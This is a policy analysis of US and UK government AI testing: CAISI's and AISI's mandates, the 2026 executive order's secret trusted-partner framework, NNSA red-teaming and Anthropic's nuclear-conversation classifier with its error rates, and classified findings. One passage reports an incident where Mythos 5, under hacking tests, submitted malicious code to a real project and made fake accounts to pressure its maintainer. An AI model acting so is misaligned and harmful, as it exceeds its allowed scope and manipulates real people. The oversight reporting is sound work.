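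*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, expanded CAISI's work in the same direction. It called on the centre to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, together with agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyber-attacks, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Britain, by contrast, had declared political speech outside its institute's focus. The plan also called on NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guide to AI risks. It gave outside researchers a smaller role, mainly through regular meetings at which they and federal agencies would compare evaluation methods.

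CAISI has carried out the foreign assessments. NIST reports that the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, and later assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, so a university with enough computing power could check the results by repeating the tests. But the centre has very little money and is spending some of it on models that outsiders can already study. Kyle's instruction to test models "wherever they come from" could lead AISI to assess foreign models too, though he named no adversary and asked for no ranking of national industries.

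When NIST announced further testing agreements in May 2026, it said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements with American developers to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

### How far the documents can be trusted

A mandate sets out what an institute may be asked to do and what it can refuse, but it is a poor record of how staff spend their time. The founding paper said only that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas. If, for example, AISI had eight people testing for bias in January 2025 and none a year later, the announcement would have ended a real programme. If it never had more than one, Kyle could truthfully say both that the work would not change and that bias was no longer part of it. Staff lists and test records for the two years would show which was the case, but the published mandates do not contain them.

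Omissions from an announcement are especially unreliable evidence that work will stop. The British documents of February 2025 do not mention persuasion or safeguards, yet the AI Security Institute now lists both as research areas, along with alignment, control of AI systems and societal resilience. Anyone who treated the announcement as a full list would have wrongly predicted that work on persuasion and safeguards would end. Bias, which ministers explicitly ruled out, is not among the areas listed. An explicit exclusion therefore seems to be better evidence than an omission, although this is only one case.

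By contrast, the American centre's third name, CAISSI, came with a possible change in control but almost no change in mandate. In *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the order behind the name, signed on 29 September, gave President Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. NIST's website lists the same six tasks for the centre as in June 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI" and two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory changed to "NIST staff".

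Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. Cairncross's office deals mainly with cyber defence, so a security body may have helped run the centre since about April 2026. The centre's list of tasks stayed the same when its name changed during that period.

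The evidence for this comes largely from unnamed officials. In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a looser account, carried by ABC News, in which staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the article feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Neither group discussed control by a security agency. Establishing such control would require evidence of what Cairncross's office had asked the centre to test, delay or leave out.

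## Who decides who sees a model first

The National Cyber Director's office can affect research on frontier models without a role inside CAISI, by influencing who receives a new model and in what order. A tester who gets the model last may finish too late for the results to change the release.

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 15 April. If nobody else set the order, it would give the model to American officials, AISI and a non-profit evaluator on the same day, and each would have 45 days. If the officials must go first and take 30 days, the other two have 15. If agreeing terms takes another week, they have eight, though both could still truthfully say that they had pre-deployment access.

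Controlling the list of recipients is a harsher restriction. A group that is not on the list cannot use the model until the public launch, and then it gets the version with refusals and filters.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives security officials a part in deciding who gets early access to models and in what order. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for early access. They were the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the director of the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary,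 who acted through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

The testing process is a classified set of benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and it also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director determines that threshold after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this gives the final word to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Although the director's stated role concerns the threshold, setting it in secret largely determines which models are covered.

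The definition depends only on a model's hacking ability, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but this wording doesn't entitle anyone to see them.

For a covered model, the order sets out a sequence:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development meets the definition.
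2. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who receive the model early.
4. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

The 30-day limit was a compromise. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. But the limit covers only how long the government can have access before the trusted partners do. Under the order, a narrow release to partners is expected to come before any broad one, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The order sets no limit on how long that narrow release may last, so a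 university group that is not a partner could wait much longer than 30 days and gains little from the reduction from 90.

All of this is voluntary on paper. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and that the courts would have stopped it. Another article in the journal argued that the order laid a sturdy foundation for reviewing frontier models, but that the administration had undermined it by refusing to make it binding.

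### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Within the month, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios, whose 25 June report relied on one unnamed source, called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. CNN also relied on one source, possibly the same person. According to Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, OpenAI and the administration both saw the model as "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking skills had already alarmed officials.

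OpenAI announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

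Altman's post is unusually good evidence that the request influenced OpenAI, because it describes what the company would have done otherwise. Everyone outside the small group waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended. The delay is tolerable for most academic work, but it matters more to someone trying to find a dangerous flaw before millions of people use the model.

OpenAI said it told the government who was taking part, which leaves open whether officials chose the partners or were asked for permission. The rules were also unclear at the time because the voluntary framework did not yet exist, as OpenAI executives said in a briefing, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

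CNBC reported in July that the government had taken control of the partner lists, which Anthropic and OpenAI had until then drawn up themselves through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A repost of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), shows that it relied on two unnamed people. A White House official, also unnamed, denied it, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*). On that evidence alone, an outsider had little reason to prefer either account.

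### A framework nobody outside may read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Three days later, the administration discussed the review plan with leading technology companies at the White House. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan exempts open models, a distinction that the order does not make. Researchers who work on open-weight models therefore have no new access process to go through.

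*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open models had largely missed the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the document published. On 1 September Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group complained that the executive branch was choosing which customers could use the technology, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts.

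The government refused to release any records, but in such a lawsuit it has to list and describe what it is withholding. The list it sent on 30 October is the best evidence so far about trusted partners. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary on a small website, describes 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another 28, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages to AI companies identifying the trusted partners cleared for pre-release access to a covered model. The government says it withheld those 28 because it derived the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office.

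This supports CNBC's sources about partners, because the government referred to clearance when it described its own messages in a lawsuit. The White House official may still have been right about public launches, which the list does not cover. Most likely, companies propose customers and officials clear them.

The officials' influence depends on how much the cleared list differs from the one the company submitted. If a company submitted 40 names and officials cleared all 40, they changed nothing except perhaps the date of access. If they cleared only 25, they shut out 15 organisations that the company would have served. Measuring this influence would require comparing the submitted lists with the cleared ones, and both are secret.

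The earliest message is from the day before OpenAI's limited preview and more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government matched only one record to the request about legal authority, a draft executive order from 24 May, and it withheld that too. A draft order gives officials no legal power, although the discussion in it may point to a source of that power.

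### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that four steps together created a licensing system, though none did so alone: the June order, the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later, the request to OpenAI two weeks after that, and the secret framework. The argument relies heavily on OpenAI's fear of being treated as Anthropic was. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, had already suggested on 16 June that the action against Anthropic might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

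The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a different administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. It objects to a president holding such a power in secret. In its example, officials could make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

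The administration replies that the order rules out licensing and that companies remain free to decide. This seems legally correct, since a developer that ignored the framework would not break any rule in the order. But it does not answer the critics, whose claim is about what a sensible company would do after June.

The critics seem right about early access, since the government's own list of records describes partners as cleared. They are less clearly right about public release. The clearest case there is GPT-5.6, where OpenAI confirmed the request but the evidence for the later approval is a press report. One delayed launch, by a company that had just seen a rival punished, suggests a general system of permission but does not establish one.

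A real licensing system might serve researchers better than the June order does, because licensing schemes usually have published criteria, a named official who decides, and some way to appeal. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and a laboratory that officials remove from a company's list may never learn it was listed.

### The models withheld from AISI

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The announcement did not say that officials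 had told Anthropic to leave AISI out.

An accident in July might also have made Anthropic hesitate to send Mythos 5.1 to AISI. Models that AISI was testing for hacking skills had acted against real people outside the test. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) recounts that, in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported no real-world harm and has since strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not linked its decision to the incident, and a restriction to American organisations would have excluded AISI even without it.

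On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) collects these responses. The public evidence for the request comes from unnamed people, but it is considerably stronger than a single anonymous source because they include officials of two governments who spoke to different news organisations.

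A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. One was that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also relayed. This makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks, since their defenders would want to fix the flaws before anyone else learned of them. It is a weaker reason for withholding a model with ordinary hacking skills.

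The other reason was that the developers were American. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, it is odd that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI had missed. Perhaps American reviewers had previously finished early enough to leave AISI some time, or the official was describing a new policy as an old one.

The request may have come too late to keep all the new models from AISI entirely. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If those launches were open to ordinary customers, AISI could have paid for access. It would still have lost access before release and any version with reduced safeguards, neither of which outsiders can buy.

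AISI's public response was mild. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. AISI had no legal right to access models, so it could do little more than test those already on sale and ask ministers to raise the matter in Washington.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give models to AISI before release without displeasing the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

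The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, but the actual interruption was probably longer. On 9 September, 32 days before news of the reversal, the press reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, and the request must have been made before Politico heard of it. The end date is also uncertain, because developers may not have delivered a model as soon as they had permission to share it. Only AISI or the developers could say when the next one arrived.

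A security body in Washington thus interrupted the work of a civilian institute in London that it did not own, fund or staff. Academics lost little directly, since AISI's grants did not promise them unreleased models, but the interruption hurt them indirectly if it delayed AISI's published findings or reduced the number of models covered. The dispute could also return. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unknown whether the secret framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article on licensing, so the two pieces are not independent support for that argument.

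### Could a university be a trusted partner?

Nothing in the order prevents researchers from being trusted partners. The text does not define the term, limit it to companies, or require a particular nationality or a security clearance. The stated purpose is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". A university group that looks for flaws in hospital software would easily fit that purpose. An evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research, studying whether a model deceives its users, would have to rely on the vaguer words "secure innovation". A sociologist studying how a model influences voters would have a hard time arguing that the work fits.

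Another passage in the order suggests who its drafters had in mind. It tells officials to help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Section 3 mentions researchers only as possible recipients of the government's assessments, so they could learn how well a model had scored without being able to use it.

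The method of selection is a bigger obstacle than the wording. If the government chooses partners from customer lists, an organisation first has to be a customer, which favours large companies. A non-profit evaluator usually deals with a developer as a critic, often under a special agreement. The developer would have to nominate the evaluator, and might prefer to use its influence with officials for a bank that pays millions of dollars a year.

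No university or non-profit evaluator is publicly known to be a trusted partner, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because the government has withheld the names of all the partners it has cleared. Even companies struggle to find out how to join. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, and reported confusion about the programme outside the administration.

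Membership might also reduce an evaluator's independence. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's advice to clients, the government may ask partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. A bank can probably accept that, but an evaluator that wants to publish a finding that embarrasses both the developer and the government would need to know the terms before joining, and they are not public.

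## Classified testing with nuclear and intelligence agencies

Even a trusted partner with early access, plenty of time and no filters on the model cannot fully test its knowledge of nuclear weapon design without a security clearance. Scoring an answer requires knowing whether it is right, and American law forbids the people who know from telling anyone without clearance. An uncleared physicist could check the answer only against the open literature. If the literature contains an error, the physicist will mistake a useless answer that repeats it for a dangerous one, and will mark a dangerous answer that corrects it as wrong.

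Weapons specialists also know which steps people have failed at when trying to build a weapon. A model that explains only the easy steps adds little to the threat, even if its answers sound impressive. Even the test questions can be sensitive, because a reader can learn from a precise question what matters.

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability without classified information by building a practice network and checking whether the model breaks in. They need clearance only when the network copies a real one whose weaknesses are classified. The case for classified testing is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons, an area where Anthropic has described its work with the government in some detail.

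### Anthropic and the NNSA

In April 2024 the NNSA, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail, in this case by getting it to help with a nuclear or radiological weapon. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Testing there let NNSA staff ask questions they could not have typed into the public service.

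Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found, so the public still can't tell whether there were any problems or how serious they were. The company told Axios that it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

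1. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to give the list to Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
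4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could simply share real examples. With the invented prompts, an NNSA specialist could tell Anthropic that a label was wrong without explaining the physics behind the correction.

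### What the test scores mean

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and labeled the other 5.2% benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out. It flagged none of the benign prompts, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

These figures also imply the rough makeup of the test set, because every error was a missed harmful prompt. The misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful. If there were a little over 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, so the test is weak evidence for a claim of no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts would still flag none of the 80 almost half the time.

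An error rate of 1% sounds small, but it matters a great deal when misuse is rare. The share of flags that are correct is

share correct = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, p is the proportion of conversations that are harmful, and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose the classifier screens a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Both numbers are invented, since Anthropic has not published real ones. With a detection rate of 94.8%, the results would be:

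| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A classifier with the 1% rate in the bottom row would have been right in more than 99% of its flags on the test set, because nearly three quarters of the prompts in that set were harmful.

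The tool can be useful even if only a low share of its flags are correct. Reading about 1,100 conversations to find 95 attempts at weapons work would be well worth the effort. Closing accounts because of a flag alone would be much worse, since about ten innocent people would lose access for every guilty one. Anthropic instead combines the classifier with other tools. When events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier therefore raises some false alarms in real use, but Anthropic does not give the rate.

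The detection rate is probably optimistic too, because Anthropic adjusted the classifier over repeated rounds of similar prompts and does not mention holding back a separate set for the final score. Anthropic does report an encouraging result from real use, where the classifier caught test prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But those prompts were deliberately alarming, whereas a competent spy would try to make their prompts look like a student's questions.

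### What outsiders can check

The model went into the secret environment, and Anthropic later sent the NNSA its classifier's results. Anthropic received the list of warning signs, the example prompts and the corrections. The public received a description of the method and a handful of percentages, but not the red-team findings or the correct answers to weapons questions. Anthropic also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so rival companies may learn more about the classifier than any university does.

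Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater" on the AI Now Institute's website. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, which she thinks may be the case.

This is a good objection to the idea that Claude might leak secrets, but a weaker one to the idea that it might help someone make sense of public material. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, showed in 1976 how easily someone could design a nuclear weapon on paper from public information alone. A model trained on the same kind of material might do some of that work for a weaker student. A paper design is still a long way from a weapon, so the help might not matter much. The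 NNSA's red-team results bear directly on this disagreement, but Khlaaf cannot see them.

Outsiders could check the classifier's false-alarm rate without access to secrets. A nuclear engineering department has thousands of harmless questions in its problem sets and exams. If Anthropic let the department run them through the classifier, the result would be a far better estimate than 80 invented prompts can give. Only the detection rate depends on knowledge that the NNSA has to guard, so secrecy only partly explains why nobody outside has repeated the test. The other reason is that Anthropic has chosen not to give outsiders the access they would need. It has some reason for caution, since a person who can query the classifier freely can also learn how to evade it.

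### The 2024 memorandum and TRAINS

Six months after the NNSA began its tests, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made such work a standing government task. It put the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in charge of voluntary unclassified tests before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. It assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department instead, mainly through the NNSA. The memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks. It called for a plan for future classified tests on chemical and biological threats, where the government had less in place.

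The nuclear instructions were the most demanding. The Energy Department had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days, and no more than 30 days after the NNSA received the model. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more capable. The second test matters because a hostile government that stole a model would probably retrain it.

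Any agency that tested an AI system for safety had to send its results to the civilian institute within 30 days, as far as classification allowed. Unclassified tests were also supposed to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate, so the security agencies' growing role did not at first displace those subjects.

On 20 November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce to bring the testers together, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

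- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, which fund and carry out medical research.

The members jointly develop test methods, assess risks and red-team models. Their work covers subjects ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, with CAISI as chair.

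TRAINS widened access within government. One of the laboratories, Pacific Northwest, sent two representatives, including Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist. Baweja said the taskforce gave AI safety experts a chance to evaluate models before deployment (PNNL, 2024). A university psychologist with the same training and the same research question has no equivalent route, because the founding members are all government bodies.

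In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly. The published text does not mention TRAINS and contains no instruction to test models for nuclear risk, though the classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may contain one. The Anthropic partnership began before the old memorandum, so the repeal did not necessarily end it.

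The new memorandum gives the civilian centre, CAISI, a smaller role in published policy. Unlike the old one, it is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary, and its public text no longer requires the NSA and other agencies to send CAISI their test results, even if they find something alarming. CAISI can still test models under its own agreements. The NSA, its parent department and the Director of National Intelligence are to produce standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and to publish them "where appropriate". The security agencies are also to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff.

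### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

CAISI gained a different route to classified testing in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says the agreements support testing in classified environments, and that developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards turned off. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give CAISI feedback through TRAINS. An NSA specialist can thus try a realistic attack on a model CAISI has obtained, without CAISI having to hire the specialist or negotiate a separate deal for the NSA.

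NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased. This is good evidence that companies were handing over models, but much weaker evidence of how closely CAISI examined them, because NIST does not say how many of the tests were classified or how long they took. The count covers the centre's work to date, so most or all of the evaluations came before the new agreements. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the three companies' models would be tested in classified environments. This goes a little further than NIST's wording, since an agreement can permit classified tests without any being run.

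Industry liked the arrangement. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right place in government for this work. Companies have reason to prefer one civilian contact to separate requests from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

The value of the more than 40 evaluations to outsiders depends on how many of the results they can read. In a letter the month after the agreements, a senator asked about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (U.S. Senate, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

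### The NSA's growing role

The June 2026 executive order made the NSA a central tester of AI models and let its director decide which ones count as covered frontier models. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that the director would decide using a classified benchmark that no outsider could see or contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026).

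In September the NSA began to reorganise around five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the centres should be fully working by January. The main purpose was to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. An AI centre of equal rank with the China centre would probably have more staff and more influence within the agency, but it is unclear whether it would use them to test commercial models or to spy with AI.

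The NSA already had an AI Security Center, which is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. According to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, it is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and Matishak's sources did not know what would happen to the Collaboration Center. The security centre invites universities to work with it on protecting AI in national security systems and the defence industry, so a group studying how hackers corrupt training data would fit easily. A group studying deception by chatbots might also fit, because the centre defines its subject as stopping AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The invitation does not promise access to any company's model.

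The NSA shares some of its knowledge with the public, mainly as advice. On 20 October its centre joined CAISI, CISA and others in publishing guidance on how to prepare for incidents involving AI, according to the NSA. Guidance of this kind can help a hospital decide what to do, but researchers can't learn from it which models failed which tests.

VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei names no source and does not identify the models. They could include the two Anthropic models that the government forced off the market in June, in which case less of this is new. If the account is right, a poor result in a classified test can stop a release, and outsiders might never learn that the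 model existed.

### Britain's partnerships

AISI has security partners of its own, but little information about their testing is public. Neither the announcement of its partnership with the defence laboratory Dstl nor Kyle's letter about it described a test or gave a result. When a minister told the Lords about AISI's work with the NCSC, the work described was advice to companies.

Anthropic has praised its government testers but given less detail about who did what. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company said it had given both institutes access to its systems at various stages of development, and praised governments' deep expertise in fields such as cybersecurity. Because this praise covers both countries together, it doesn't show what GCHQ or Dstl contributed.

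AISI is much better funded than CAISI, so it should be better able to question what its security partners tell it. This advantage is greater for hacking, which AISI's own staff can test, than for chemical weapons, where a defence chemist's judgement may depend on classified work that an AISI tester without clearance cannot see.

### Expertise without replication

Some nuclear questions require testers with security clearances. Even with full access to a model, a university could not grade an answer about weapon design, and a company testing alone would be guessing. Classified knowledge can also be useful outside the agency that holds it. For example, Anthropic could build a classifier from the NNSA's list of warning signs without learning everything the NNSA knows.

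Scientists without clearance cannot repeat classified tests, and repetition is how scientists usually find mistakes. If the NNSA's testers overlooked a way of asking the question, only someone else with clearance could discover the omission. The government could have one of its three nuclear weapons laboratories repeat another's tests. The 2024 memorandum called for the Energy Department to tell the president each year whether its methods were adequate. The public text of the replacement includes no such provision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely on trust in institutions. By that standard, knowing that the NNSA tested a model justifies some confidence in it but is a poor substitute for evidence.

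The encryption scare of late 2026 shows that secrecy need not prevent replication permanently. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. OpenAI and Anthropic then said publicly that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Because the companies made this discovery, and checking a proof does not require classified reference answers, a cryptographer without clearance could check the mathematics if given the details. The government's reason for secrecy is that people still use the vulnerable systems. That reason weakens as people replace them, whereas nuclear weapon designs stay dangerous for much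 longer.

Even in the nuclear case, much of what another scientist would want to know reveals nothing about weapons. This includes whether the NNSA tested the released version of Claude or an earlier one, whether anyone switched off its refusals or retrained it before testing, and how many days the testers had. Anthropic or the NNSA could probably provide this information in a paragraph, which would let readers judge how hard the testers had tried.

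## How findings become secret

Suppose a physicist at an American university tests an unreleased model after its developer has switched off its refusals. In 12 of 50 attempts, the model corrects a mistake in the open literature on enriching uranium. She has no security clearance, has never been shown a secret by an official, and is funded by a charity. She has also sent a draft of her paper to AISI. Whether the public can read the paper may depend on who controls the information, what the information is about, what she signed to get access to the model, and how AISI responds if a journalist asks for its copy of the draft.

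### Four routes to secrecy

| Route | Who decides | Test | How long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal classification (US) | An official with classification authority | Disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security | Usually up to 25 years, longer for some subjects | The public can request a review, then go to an interagency panel |
| Restricted Data (US nuclear information) | Congress set the category; the Energy Department interprets it | Subject matter alone | Until the department declassifies it | Anyone can propose declassification; the department decides |
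| Contract or prepublication review | The developer or agency that gave access | Whatever the agreement specifies | Whatever the agreement specifies, often for life in intelligence work | Usually internal, then the courts |
| Freedom of Information Act exemptions (UK) | The public body holding the information; a minister can certify that an exemption applies | Section 23: a listed security body supplied the information, or it relates to one. Section 24: national security requires withholding it | No fixed end, though section 23 weakens for old records in the National Archives | Internal review, the Information Commissioner, then a tribunal |

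Officials probably couldn't classify the physicist's paper. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, they can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. Her result falls outside the order because the charity funded her work. If the NNSA had supplied her questions, officials could classify those questions and any answers that revealed them. The order also forbids classifying information to hide a mistake or spare someone embarrassment. That should protect a finding that only embarrasses a company or an official, but outsiders can't check whether officials followed the rule because they can't read a withheld finding.

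Classification mainly binds people who have accepted access to secrets. To stop anyone else from publishing, the government generally has to persuade a court. Mark and Scher (2025) cite the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 in *Governing AI R&D*. The New York Times had obtained classified Defense Department research on the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court let it publish because the government had not shown that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher favour classifying some AI research but expect the government to struggle to meet that standard without hard evidence of harm.

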